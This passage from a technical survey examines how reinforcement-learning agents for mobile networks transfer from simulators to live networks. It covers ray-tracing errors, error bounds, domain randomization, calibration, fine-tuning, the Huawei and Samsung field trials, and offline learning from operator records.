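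Adjusting material parameters also can't correct a wrong map. At 3.5 GHz, a radio wave has a wavelength of about 8.6 cm. If a wall in the model is 2 cm out of place, a wave that bounces straight back from it travels about 4 cm too far or too little, enough to turn an echo that strengthens the signal into one that weakens it. Ruah and colleagues review a method that estimates these shifts along with the materials. In a test with one misplaced wall, it did much better than ordinary calibration, but they conclude that calibration can't remove the gap entirely.

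Patel (2026), in *Do Ray-Traced Cities Make a Better Channel Prior for an Unseen Site?*, found that a result from simulation can reverse on real signals. A base station estimates each phone's channel from a few known signals, and does this better if it starts with a good description of typical channels. Patel took one such description from ray-traced cities and another from the 3GPP models. In simulation, the ray-traced description was better than the 3GPP one in 11 of 14 cities. On channels measured in a real street that he had not modelled, the ray-traced description was worse on all three antenna arrays. The table gives his results for one of the arrays.

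| Source of the description | Estimation error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ray tracing, mirror-like reflections only | −14.7 dB |
| Ray tracing with scattering, simulated users too far away | −17.6 dB |
| Ray tracing with tuned scattering, users at the right distance | −16.0 dB |
| 3GPP models | −17.9 dB |
| Measurements from the street itself | −20.5 dB |

In the simulated channels, 89–100% of the energy arrived in the first 160 nanoseconds, compared with 79–84% in the street measurements, probably because the maps lacked vehicles, trees and facade details. Adding scattering to the simulation nearly closed the gap, but only when the simulated users were at a median distance of 46 metres, whereas the real users had been at 18–20 metres. Correcting the distance made the match worse because the two errors had partly cancelled out.

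A model of the actual site did not necessarily help either. Patel fitted a model of a hallway to measurements from one part of it, and in another part the model was 4.5 dB worse than the 3GPP models. These results come from a single-author preprint and one measuring system, and they concern channel estimation, so ray tracing might not be equally poor for choosing an antenna tilt. They do show that a detailed map is not evidence that a model is accurate.

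Some simulator errors change the performance indicators an agent would observe. Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT*, measured channels at 20 positions in a small laboratory, then ran the measured and ray-traced channels through the same real base station and phone. Signal strength and quality differed most near the furniture, where the model treated thin plywood as ordinary wood and ignored a table's metal legs. The simulator was also inaccurate at a distance of about 35 cm from the transmitting antenna, but this matters much less when simulating a street.

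### Errors in movement, traffic and software

Simulators often simplify movement to save computing time. Sionna RT can keep a moving phone's paths fixed and change only their phases. Patel found that this matches a full recalculation for up to about 10 ms for nearly all users, which is long enough for a few link-adaptation decisions but much too short for a handover. The shortcut can also skew comparisons between methods. In Patel's simulations, a simple predictor that assumes fixed paths beat neural networks by 1.8 to 12 dB when predicting at least 2 ms ahead. The simulator made the same assumption, so the advantage could shrink on real channels.

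The base station's software can cause a gap even if the simulator models the channel and traffic correctly. Le and Nikaein (2023) studied this in *RAN Simulator Is NOT What You Need* with Twin5G, a training system they built at EURECOM around OAI. An agent had to divide radio capacity among factory vehicles sending video. Each vehicle needed 20 Mbit/s and a round-trip time of at most 50 ms. The agent could add or remove one transmission slot every 10 ms, within a budget of 260 slots a second.

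For comparison, Le and Nikaein trained another policy on a "simulator" that was the same OAI software with a different rule for choosing data rates. The original software adjusts the rates according to how many transmissions fail, while the simulator used a rule based on 3GPP's standards. A number of slots that is just enough under one rule may be too few or too many under the other. A third policy used standard DQN, without the budget or the limits on each action.

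They reported that the Twin5G policy improved service quality by 16% and predictability by 19%, where predictability means how well results in training matched those in testing. They gave only this pair of figures for the comparisons with both other policies. They said the simulator-trained policy gave poorer service because of the changed rule, but the standard policy was unpredictable because it had never learned that other vehicles might take some of its capacity. The 19% may therefore have little to do with simulators. The three-page demonstration supports checking packet handling carefully, but it does not support the paper's general advice against using simulators, particularly as Twin5G's own channel came from a 3GPP statistical model.

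Delay is easy to overlook because many simulators pause while the agent chooses an action, whereas real base-station software keeps running. Le and Nikaein therefore cut the time from measurement to action to under 2 ms. When they deliberately raised it to 10 ms, training went so badly that they left that version out of the tests. In ColO-RAN, a research platform on Colosseum, this delay averaged 114 ms. A simulator should give the agent measurements as old as those it will get in service and apply its actions as late as the live network will.

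The simulator should also offer only the controls that exist on the live network, because a policy that relies on any others can't be deployed. ColO-RAN's agents could divide capacity between three slices (shares of the network set aside for different kinds of service) and choose one of three scheduling rules for each. They could not choose which phone to serve next, because that decision has to be made too quickly for an outside controller, although an engineer could easily add that control to a simulator.

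### What happened when agents trained on a running network

Training an agent on the network itself might avoid the gap. In *ColO-RAN* (2022), Polese, Bonati and colleagues tested this without risk to customers by emulating seven base stations and 42 users in central Rome. They recorded more than 73 hours of operation and trained an agent on the records. They then changed the traffic so that all users received data at the same rate, and let the agent keep learning on a running base station.

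Throughput fell and fluctuated more while the agent tried random actions. It recovered as the agent found better actions, and was best once exploration stopped. With the new traffic, the retrained agent delivered about 2 Mbit/s more per cell than the original at the 80th percentile. With the old traffic, the two agents performed comparably. The extra training took about 30% fewer steps than the original training but more time, because the agent could explore only one configuration at a time on the running network, compared with 45 at once on the records.

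Polese and colleagues also moved the agent to Arena, an indoor testbed, where it controlled one base station and three smartphones. Its choice of actions stayed about as settled as before, whereas the earlier change of traffic had unsettled it. They concluded that the agent generalizes better to new radio conditions than to new traffic. This result comes from one agent in one sequence of tests, and settled choices do not necessarily mean good service, but it suggests that an operator should spend some of its simulator budget on modeling traffic as well as radio conditions.

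Polese and colleagues doubt that an operator could tolerate such a drop in service, and the O-RAN guidelines they followed advise against training on a live network. They recommend facilities such as Colosseum for this stage. That advice is consistent with the 2022 results, although a policy trained on an emulator still depends on the traffic and channels that the emulator's engineers chose.

### How small errors add up

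The simulation lemma bounds the error in a simulator's estimate of a policy's value. V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s on the live network, and V̂(s) is the same sum in the simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and the simulator's expected reward differs from the network's by at most e in any state.

The other error, p, measures how far the simulator's probabilities for the next state are from the network's. Suppose a cell has a 10% chance of being overloaded in the next interval, but the simulator uses 12.5%. The probabilities of "overloaded" and "not overloaded" are each off by 0.025, for a total of 0.05. This total is the L1 distance, and p is the largest L1 distance across all states.

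The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With P and P̂ as the probabilities of moving to each next state s′, the difference between the two values has three parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The reward difference is at most e. In the first sum, V lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the midpoint R/(2(1 − γ)) from every V changes nothing, and what remains is never larger than that midpoint. This part is therefore at most γpR/(2(1 − γ)). The last part is at most γD, where D is the largest value error in any state. Together these give

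D ≤ e + γpR / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ e/(1 − γ) + γpR / (2(1 − γ)²)

The square in the last term makes the limit grow quickly as the horizon lengthens. With e = 0, p = 0.05 and R = 1, the limit is 2.25 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible gap is 10. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 247.5, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 100.

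Part of the problem is the proof, which counts the same probability error again at every step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead follow how much the real and simulated futures still overlap. At least 1 − p/2 of the overlap survives each step, here 97.5%, so after 28 steps slightly less than half may be left. Their limit is

D ≤ R/(1 − γ) − (R − e) / (1 − γ(1 − p/2))

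and they construct a case that reaches it exactly. They also show that the policy that is best in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the value error.

| With e = 0, p = 0.05, R = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Value error, simulation lemma | 2.25 | 247.5 |
| Value error, Lobel and Parr | 1.84 | 71.2 |
| Loss from using the simulator's best policy | 3.67 | 142.4 (uninformative) |

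With decisions every 15 minutes, γ = 0.9 gives most weight to the next few hours and γ = 0.99 to about a day. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 while keeping the lemma's limit at the same fraction of the highest value requires a simulator with a p of 0.0045, eleven times smaller. Lowering γ is easier than improving the simulator, but it makes the agent give less weight to later rewards.

These are worst cases. In Lobel and Parr's example, the simulator has a small chance at every step of moving to a state that never earns another reward, while the real system never goes there. Many errors in a network fade much faster. A badly timed handover, for example, hardly matters once the phone has left the area. Errors about growing queues or cells that stay asleep last longer, so engineers should test the simulator most thoroughly on these. The lemma can't replace such tests, because p covers every state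 the network could be in, so nobody can measure it.

### Testing the simulator before trusting it

Validation needs data that played no part in calibration. Random measurements from the same streets and days are too easy a test, because neighbouring points share the same buildings and traffic. Setting aside whole areas and later weeks is better. In Patel's hallway model, for example, calibration reduced the error in received power from 4.2 to 2.4 dB in the corridor but raised it from 11.0 to 16.0 dB in the adjoining lobby.

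Most validation compares ordinary outputs, such as the spread of signal strength and throughput under the current settings. But an agent needs the simulator to predict what happens when a setting changes. The following illustrative figures give the average throughput in Mbit/s near a cell border before and after an operator raises the handover offset.

| | Offset 0 dB | Offset 3 dB | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
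| Live network | 12.0 | 13.0 | +1.0 |
| Simulator A | 12.1 | 11.9 | −0.2 |
| Simulator B | 10.8 | 11.9 | +1.1 |

Simulator A's outputs are almost exactly right under the current setting, while Simulator B's are 10% too low. But an agent would learn the right action by training in B, whereas in A it would learn to leave the offset unchanged. An engineer who tested only ordinary outputs would choose A.

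Operators can use their records of past changes to offsets and tilts for this test. For each change, the simulator should start from the conditions measured beforehand and predict the difference afterwards. Similar cells that were not changed show how much of the real difference came from traffic or weather. Past changes seldom cover everything an agent might do, so operators may need to make some small, deliberate changes, or else forbid the agent from using unchecked settings.

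The settings that a simulator rates badly need checking too. Jiang (2018) proved in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that a simulator that is wrong about only one combination of state and action can be useless in the worst case, if the agent doesn't know which combination it is. In his example, an agent must find the only gate in a wall and the simulator shows no gate, so the agent has to try the wall piece by piece, just as it would without a simulator. On a network, if the simulator overrates an antenna tilt, the first trial will expose the error, but if it wrongly predicts that a good tilt leaves a street without coverage, the agent will never choose that tilt and the error can go unnoticed for years.

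Engineers can measure how the simulator's error grows over time by starting it from a recorded state, applying the recorded actions and comparing its output with the records after one, four and sixteen intervals. If the error is small after one interval but large after sixteen, the simulator may still be good enough for decisions with short-lived effects. Engineers should also compare its error with that of a simple alternative, such as a statistical model or the assumption that nothing will change.

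A task that is easier in the simulator than in reality is a warning sign. Manukyan and colleagues located phones by comparing their signals with those at known positions. The average error was 86 metres when all the signals were simulated and 118 metres when all were real. It rose to 227 metres when they compared real phones' signals with simulated ones.

Patel wrote down what would count as success before each main experiment, which made it harder to explain away a bad result. His first analysis of a factory hall was still wrong. It put the 3GPP models 10–12 dB behind a description based on measurements from the site, as he had predicted, but a review found that a drifting clock offset in the recordings had left him analysing mostly noise. After the correction, the difference was 2.1–2.8 dB, no larger than in the street.

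## Training in simulation for use on the live network

A policy can do well in a carefully tested simulator and still fail on the live network, because the simulator never matches the network completely and conditions keep changing. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2022) gave a small demonstration of this in *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks*. They trained an agent on user patterns from historical network data to divide the processing work of radio units among a pool of computers. When they added random noise to the patterns, the agent's reward dropped. The "real" network in this test was also a simulation, so the result doesn't show how large the drop would be in live service.

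Engineers have four main ways to make the transfer more likely to succeed, each with its own assumption.

| Method | What the engineers do | What has to be true | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Vary the simulator's conditions during training | The live network falls within the chosen range | Live measurements lie outside that range |
| Calibration | Fit the simulator to measurements of the target network | The measurements reveal the parameters that matter, and conditions stay similar | Very different fits match the records equally well |
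| Similar inputs | Convert simulated and live measurements to one format | Inputs that look alike call for the same action | A program can easily tell the live inputs from the simulated ones |
| Adaptation with live data | Continue training on live measurements | The new data correct errors without erasing what simulation taught | Predictions for untried settings change sharply |

### Varying the simulator's conditions

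In domain randomization, the simulator draws new conditions ξ before each training episode, such as the traffic, the users' positions and speeds, and the interference. The engineers choose the distribution p from which it draws them. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

where J(π, ξ) is the expected discounted sum of rewards under conditions ξ.

Suppose the engineers don't know how much signal the buildings in a district absorb. The table gives illustrative rewards for three antenna tilts.

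| Tilt | Low absorption | High absorption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 6° | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 8° | 12 | 4 | 8.0 |

An agent that trains only with low absorption chooses 8° and earns just 4 if the real buildings absorb a lot. If both conditions are equally common in training, it chooses 6°, which isn't the best tilt for either condition but is acceptable in both. The choice depends on p, because 8° has the highest average once low absorption makes up more than five sevenths of the episodes. An agent that can infer the absorption from its measurements doesn't have to compromise, which is another reason to give it a history of observations.

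In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025), Demirel, Wang and colleagues recommend the method for mobile networks but name three drawbacks. They work at Ericsson, and they ran their own link-adaptation tests only in simulation. One drawback is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with five values each give 9.8 million combinations, which would take more than 18 years to simulate at a minute each. Random sampling avoids running them all, but it leaves some important combinations very rare. If a full stadium, a storm and a failed neighbouring cell each appear independently in one episode in 20, all three appear together in one in 8,000. Engineers who are concerned about that combination should add it to the training deliberately.

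Randomization can also produce impossible scenarios, from which the agent learns the wrong lessons. Demirel and colleagues mention a radio channel with no power loss and a 100-metre cell with hundreds of phones in it. They advise engineers to set physically plausible limits. These limits can also be too strict, since a full stadium can put hundreds of phones in such a cell. Sampling related conditions together also helps, because sampling them independently can produce motorway speeds inside a shopping centre.

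Varied training conditions can also make training unstable. For example, a quiet cell might earn a reward of about 50 and a crowded one about 5 whatever the agent does, while a good action adds 1. The agent can then easily credit an action with a high reward that came from the quiet cell. Demirel and colleagues warn that such training may never settle on a policy and may make the agent forget what it learned earlier. Their remedy is curriculum learning, which starts with easy or similar conditions and adds variety gradually. Engineers can also compare each result with an earlier one from the same starting conditions, which removes the difference between quiet and crowded cells from the comparison.

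Randomization works best when the engineers know which conditions will vary. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) trained an agent in simulation, varying a single parameter between 0.05 and 1 to represent different conditions on a shared network. The agent then ran on real WiFi networks on the ORBIT testbed without further training. Its average performance and consistency there were almost as good as in simulation. A commercial mobile network has many more conditions to vary, including some that its engineers may not have thought of.

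### Fitting the simulator to the target network

Calibration uses measurements of a particular network to fit the simulator to it, whereas domain randomization, as Lu and colleagues point out, does not fit the simulator to any particular network. An operator can calibrate traffic, bandwidth and software settings as well as the radio channel.

Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026) automated the fitting of a simulator to a target network in *OpenTwin*. They ran the simulator with many known configurations and trained a program to infer each configuration from the resulting measurements. They then gave the program measurements from the target network, ran the simulator with the configuration it returned, and checked whether the simulator reproduced the measurements. Afterwards, the system keeps comparing the simulator with the network and repeats the fit once enough evidence of a mismatch has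 built up, because a simulator that isn't updated becomes less accurate over time.

In simulations and on testbeds, OpenTwin reproduced the measurements with errors below 10%. It was much less reliable at recovering the configuration, with errors ranging from a few percent for some parameters to more than 100% for the size of a data buffer. Zhang and colleagues explain that different configurations can produce similar measurements.

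Two simulators can fit the same records but predict different results when an agent tries a new setting. Suppose the phones in a cell receive 20 Mbit/s on average. One simulator might reproduce that figure because weak signals limit the phones' speed, and another because their video apps don't request more data. Raising the transmission power would increase the speed only if the signals are weak. The share of radio resources in use could show which explanation is right, since phones with weak signals would use all of the cell's resources, while modest demand would leave some free. Engineers should therefore calibrate the simulator against several performance indicators at once. During training, they can widely vary any parameters that remain uncertain and vary the well-measured ones only a little.

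If engineers know where a simulator is unreliable, they can also keep the agent away from those conditions. Li and colleagues describe researchers who trained an agent to control the plasma in a nuclear fusion reactor. During training, they penalized the agent for entering a region that was unstable and difficult to model. They discovered the need for this penalty only after repeated rounds of training and deployment. A mobile operator could penalize antenna tilts that nobody has checked, but the agent might then miss a better tilt.

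### Giving the agent inputs that look alike

A simulator may have a few hundred stationary users, while the live network has millions of moving ones. A neural network that takes the number of users as an input would then receive values far outside the range it was trained on. A safer input is the share of users who receive a neighbouring cell's signal almost as strongly as their own cell's, because it lies between 0 and 1 in both settings.

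A conversion ψ turns the measurements o into an input ψ(o), which the policy uses to choose an action. Engineers can check how similar the simulated and live inputs are by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the conversion has removed the obvious differences.

ψ may also have removed information the agent needs. If ψ leaves out the frequency band, for example, two cells could produce identical inputs even though signals from one travel much farther than signals from the other, and the policy would have to treat both cells the same. Tests of the inputs can't detect this problem, because it shows up only in how the two cells respond to an action.

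Li and colleagues also review methods that learn from examples to convert simulated measurements into live ones, without needing a simulated and a live measurement of the same situation. One method trains a neural network to do this and a second to reverse it, and requires the round trip to return the original measurement. The match can still be wrong, since the first network could turn measurements of busy cells into measurements of quiet ones and the second could turn them back.

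### Huawei's antennas: from 238 simulated networks to four real ones

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2018), at Huawei, used a shared input format to transfer a tilt policy to commercial networks without any live training. Their study tested the transfer more thoroughly than most.

The agent had to adjust many antennas at once, and it had only one attempt because changing their angles can require costly site visits. With 11 possible angles for each of 50 antennas, there are about 1.2 × 10⁵² combinations. Tan and colleagues built 238 simulated networks and gave each one 10,000 random sets of starting angles, which made 2.38 million tasks. The examples they show have 30–60 cells and 400–620 stationary users.

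For each antenna, the input describes the cell and the 31 neighbours that matter most to it, for example because they cause the most interference. These cells are arranged in order of importance on a 32-by-32 grid. Each position holds 52 numbers describing relationships such as the distance between cells and the strength at which users receive their signals. The grid is the same size for a small simulated network and a large real one. The policy uses it to choose a change in the antenna's angle of between −5° and +5°.

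All the antennas use the same policy, each with its own grid. In training, the simulator applies their changes together and scores the whole network. If the score beats the best earlier one from the same starting angles by a set margin, training makes the changes more likely. Otherwise it usually makes them less likely. This rule alone could reinforce a change that harms one cell if the other cells improve enough to outweigh the harm. Tan and colleagues therefore added a check on each cell. After a good result for the whole network, training reinforces a change only if the result for that cell is also good enough, though borderline cases depend partly on chance.

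They compared this agent with a neural network that imitated a slower search method, which adjusted the angles over ten rounds. The neural network predicted 83% of the search's choices to within one degree, but the reinforcement-learning agents still scored better. The neural network was trained to match individual angles, and small errors in several neighbouring antennas can add up to a poor result for the telecom network.

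Tan and colleagues' agent improved the network-wide reward by 6.46% on average in the tasks they used to monitor training. On 5,481 new tasks in the same 238 networks, it improved the reward by 5.60%. They then tested it on 160 new, larger networks in a second simulator, Unet, which used different models of how radio waves travel outdoors and into buildings. The average improvement was 4.93%, and the reward rose in 95.7% of the tasks.

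Testing a policy in a second simulator before a field trial is useful because it shows whether the policy exploits peculiarities of the first, but it can't reveal what both simulators leave out. Neither simulator here included networks with several frequency layers or phones that combine frequencies, although the real networks had such features. The table lists all six field trials.

| Trial | Network | Cells | Improvement in signal strength (RSRP) | Improvement in signal quality (RSRQ) |
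|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, first part | 66 | 2.03% | 5.62% |
| 2 | A, second part | 47 | 3.17% | 4.86% |
| 3 | A, both parts | 113 | Not significant | Not significant |
| 4 | B | 151 | 10.79% | 6.74% |
| 5 | C | 131 | Not significant | Not significant |
| 6 | D | 159 | 9.55% | 12.42% |

Trial 3 repeated the optimization on cells that the agent had already adjusted, and it produced no improvement. Tan and colleagues say this is because the first two trials had achieved most of the gain. The result is mildly reassuring, since a faulty measurement method might have shown an improvement every time.

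Tan and colleagues suggest that network C either had little room for improvement or differed too much from the simulated networks. The agent would have worked as intended in the first case, but in the second its training would have failed to transfer. Network D had the same general arrangement of frequencies as C and improved substantially, so that arrangement alone can't explain the result. Tan and colleagues could have learned more by having engineers look for better angles on C, or by running their slower search method there.

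The four successful trials appear to compare each network before and after the change. Tan and colleagues don't mention any similar cells that kept their old tilt angles, or how long they measured. These omissions matter particularly for signal quality, because RSRQ also rises when traffic falls, so the effect of a quieter week could be mistaken for an improvement from the new tilt. RSRP does not depend on traffic in this way, but its average rises if more of the reporting phones are outdoors.

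The percentages are also ambiguous, since both indicators normally use a logarithmic scale. If the 10.79% on network B refers to received power in watts, the gain is less than half a decibel, which few users would notice. If it refers to the dBm value, a −100 dBm signal would rise to about −89 dBm, or 12 times the power. The trials therefore show that a policy trained in simulation could change three commercial networks with apparently good results, but not how much users gained.

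### How fine-tuning can erase what simulation taught

Huawei's agent did not learn from the live networks. The usual way to add live data is fine-tuning, which continues training on live measurements. But operators mostly use settings they already trust, so their measurements cover only a few of the possible settings. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more accurate for the trusted settings and much less accurate for the others.

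Suppose a model predicts the throughput near a cell border, in Mbit/s, as w₀ + w₁x, where x is the handover offset in decibels. In simulation it learned w₀ = 10 and w₁ = 1. On the live network the actual throughput is 7 + x, but the operator has only used an offset of 2 dB, where phones get 9 Mbit/s. The model predicts 12 Mbit/s at that offset, which is 3 Mbit/s too high.

Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the prediction. At x = 2, w₁ has twice the effect of w₀, so it changes twice as much. The error disappears when w₀ has fallen from 10 to 9.4 and w₁ from 1 to −0.2. The table shows how this changes the other predictions, in Mbit/s. The figures are illustrative.

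| Offset | Live network | Model from simulation | After fine-tuning | Correcting only w₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 7 | 10 | 9.4 | 7 |
| 2 dB | 9 | 12 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 6 dB | 13 | 16 | 8.2 | 13 |

The model from simulation overestimated throughput at every offset but ranked the offsets correctly. After fine-tuning, it predicts throughput at 2 dB exactly but recommends 0 dB, the worst of the three offsets. A neural network has far more weights than this model, but it shares them between settings, so correcting one prediction can make others less accurate.

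Correcting only w₀ works perfectly here because the simulator had the right slope. The operator can't check the slope from the measurements at 2 dB. Any method that preserves what the agent learned in simulation also preserves the simulator's errors, so the operator still needs some evidence of how the live network responds to changes.

A reinforcement-learning agent has a further difficulty because its own actions determine which states it encounters. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) found that agents got worse in states they had previously handled well but did not visit early in fine-tuning. In the dungeon game NetHack, standard methods of preserving earlier skills helped an agent score more than 10,000 points, compared with 5,000 for the best previous neural network. A network agent that begins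 live training in quiet weeks could similarly lose its ability to handle a festival crowd, and the operator wouldn't notice until the festival.

Li and colleagues list three kinds of remedy. Engineers can discourage the weights from moving far from their old values, mix old training data with the new, or freeze the old neural network and train additional parts. A common way to do the first is to minimize

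live error + μ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − vᵢ)²

where vᵢ is the value of weight i after simulation, μ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is large for weights that the engineers want to protect. In the example, equal values of F would shrink both corrections by the same proportion, whereas a very large F on w₁ would leave the slope almost unchanged. Mixing in simulated data also protects the slope, but it pulls the predictions back towards the simulator's overly high levels unless the model can tell which data came from where.

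Forgetting does not always happen. On the ColO-RAN platform, an agent retrained for new traffic still handled the old traffic about as well as the original agent. But an operator has to test for forgetting, ideally by running the adapted policy under the simulated conditions that the live data did not include.

Adaptation also adds administrative work. Demirel and colleagues warn that if each cell has its own fine-tuned model, an operator could have to maintain thousands of models for every function it automates. They also note that equipment makers often lack access to the live data needed for fine-tuning. The researchers would rather train one policy that works everywhere without adaptation.

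### Samsung's simulator and its prediction test

*From Digital Twin to Live Network*, by Song, Nam and colleagues, describes a Samsung Research system that combines calibration with live data. Samsung published the article without a date, but it was online by mid-May 2026.

The RealTraceNet simulator connects real base-station equipment to virtual phones. It uses 3GPP's statistical channel model, with site-specific values from ray tracing. Its developers adjust the materials in the ray tracer until its results match phone logs and base-station data. A neural network generates the users' movements from information such as the local geography and population, and they train it on the difference between simulated and live network data.

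A second model, f, predicts a performance indicator from the state of the network s and a setting a. A search then picks the setting with the best prediction:

a* = the a that maximizes f(s, a)

The system learns to predict outcomes from examples. It is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because it does not learn a policy from the rewards of its own actions or account for how a setting affects later decisions. It still faces the same transfer problem, because it has to predict outcomes for settings that the live network has rarely or never used.

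Song and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 simulated samples, then adapted it with 100,000 samples from the commercial network. They report that the two kinds of data are only about 39% similar, but don't define the measure. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning would weaken what the model had learned from simulation, so their method updates only the part that has to match the live network. The article doesn't specify which part.

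They measured the average percentage error of the predictions on live data:

error = (100 / n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

where yᵢ is the measured value, ŷᵢ the prediction and n the number of samples.

| Training data | Average error |
|---|---|
| Live data only | 12.8% |
| Simulation only | 31.0% |
| Simulation, then live data | 13.0% |

Live data corrected most of the simulator's error. But the model trained only on live data was slightly more accurate, so this test gives no evidence that simulation improved the predictions. Song and colleagues caution that the comparison was uneven, because the live-only model trained on the full live dataset while the transfer model used live data mainly for adaptation. They expect simulation to help more where live data are scarce, but don't report testing this.

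The test also could not show the main benefit that Song and colleagues claim for simulation, which is better prediction of untried settings. The live data came mostly from the narrow range of settings the operator already used, where a model trained only on live data should do well. A better test would leave some live settings out of the training data and have each model predict their effects. It should also include an ordinarily fine-tuned model. Song and colleagues argue against fine-tuning but report no result for such a model, so their argument is untested.

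An average error of 13% can be harmless or serious, depending on how the errors vary between settings. If the model is 13% too high for every setting in a cell, it still ranks them correctly. Suppose instead that ten settings all give 100 Mbit/s, and that the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 13 Mbit/s. The highest of the ten predictions will then be about 120 Mbit/s on average, so the search will appear to find a 20% gain that doesn't exist. A clear warning sign is that predicted gains consistently exceed the gains the operator later measures.

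### What Samsung's field trials compared

Song and colleagues then used the system to choose settings in three areas of a commercial network. They report that average downlink throughput rose from 131.96 to 141.56 Mbit/s, which they give as a 7.36% gain, although the increase between those figures is 7.27%. The gains were 7.3% in the metro area, 10.5% in the urban area and 12.5% in the suburban area.

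The overall gain is close to the metro figure, even though a simple average of the three areas would be 10.1%. Either nearly all the measurements came from the metro area, or the mix of areas changed between the two periods. A changed mix would make the overall figure unreliable.

The article does not give the number of cells or the length of the trial, and it mentions no comparable cells that kept their old settings, so a gain of about 7% could easily have another cause. For example, if phones share a cell's capacity equally, a drop from 15 active phones to 14 raises each phone's throughput by 7.1%. Gains in all three areas make chance a less likely explanation, but a holiday or a change of season could affect all three at once.

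Song and colleagues treat the gain as evidence that the transfer worked. Even if the new settings caused the whole gain, the live-only model might have chosen equally good settings. To find out what simulation contributed, Samsung would have to run both models on similar cells in the same weeks, alongside cells with the old settings.

Samsung has also reported larger gains from its RAN Speed Optimizer. RCR Wireless (2026) reports that Samsung trained it on data from real networks with a wide range of traffic patterns, not on limited laboratory simulations. This system also predicts the effects of settings, then recommends a separate combination for each cell. In a trial lasting several months on hundreds of cells run by the Japanese operator KDDI, Samsung (2026) found that peak-hour downlink throughput rose by 31% on average and by up to 52% in dense urban areas.

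These figures don't show that live data are better than simulation, because the two trials took place on different networks and the 31% covers only peak hours. Samsung's announcement also doesn't give a baseline for the new throughput, though it contrasts the product with the conventional practice of giving a whole group of cells the same settings. If KDDI's cells had shared settings before the trial, part of the gain may have come from tuning them individually, which a simpler method could also have done.

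## Learning from the operator's records

Operators have years of records of how their networks behaved under particular settings. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to learn a policy without trying new actions, which avoids both the simulation gap and the risk of exploring on live users. It needs the state, action, reward and next state for each decision, but operators' records are often less complete. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) describes them as summaries of performance indicators, collected at intervals or when a setting changes. The baseline policy also chose nearly all the recorded actions, which is a bigger problem and affects fine-tuning too.

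### What cautious records leave out

*Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization* (Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere, 2020) uses 309,435 records of antenna-tilt decisions from real 4G networks. The operator's rule left the tilt unchanged in most of them, so collecting more records from the same rule would mostly add more examples of unchanged tilt.

A model trained on such records can learn to ignore the action. Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*, found this using six months of records from 150 sectors (the area a base station covers in one direction) of a live network. Their models predicted the next state from recent states and an action, which was whether to switch a cell off to save energy. When the researchers changed a recorded action to "off", one model still predicted roughly the load the cell had carried in the records,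 although a cell that is off carries none. Another model predicted separately whether the cell was on, and set the load to zero if it wasn't. The two models were about equally accurate on unaltered records, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault. Engineers can find it by changing only the action and checking whether the prediction changes.

Records can mislead an agent even when the action varies. If staff raise a handover offset only on match days, when crowds reduce throughput, an agent whose records don't include the match calendar may learn to avoid the higher offset even if it helped.

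### Why untried actions look too good

The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate in the next state, which tends to be too high when the estimates are unreliable. Samsung's search for the best setting has the same problem.

For example, suppose every action earns 1 in every interval. With γ = 0.9, each action is then worth 10. The agent has thousands of records of leaving a setting alone and correctly estimates the value of that action at 10. It has almost no records of raising or lowering the setting, so those two estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. Each of the two is too low as often as it is too high, but the highest of the three estimates is about 12 on average. The target for the recorded action therefore becomes 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8.

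If the neural network then raises its estimates for the other two actions by the same amount, the next target is 13.4. The estimates eventually settle at 28, although no policy can earn more than 10. An estimate above the highest possible sum of rewards is a clear warning sign, and engineers can check for it without touching the live telecom network.

An agent learning online would try the overrated action, receive the ordinary reward and correct its estimate. Lu and colleagues point out that offline learning lacks this correction. An underrated action distorts the other estimates less, because the maximum leaves it out, but the agent may never choose it.

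### Estimating a new policy's results from old decisions

An operator can sometimes estimate how well a new policy would have done without trying it. The inverse-propensity estimator gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did:

estimated value = (1/N) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / λ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] yᵢ

Record i contains the conditions xᵢ, the action aᵢ and the outcome yᵢ. The old policy would take that action in those conditions with probability λ, and the new policy would take it with probability π. N is the number of records.

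Suppose the old policy took an action 5% of the time and the new policy would always take it. Out of 1,000 records, about 50 are useful, each with a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and the rest have a weight of zero. If the old policy never took the action, the formula would divide by zero, so no estimate exists, however many records the operator has.

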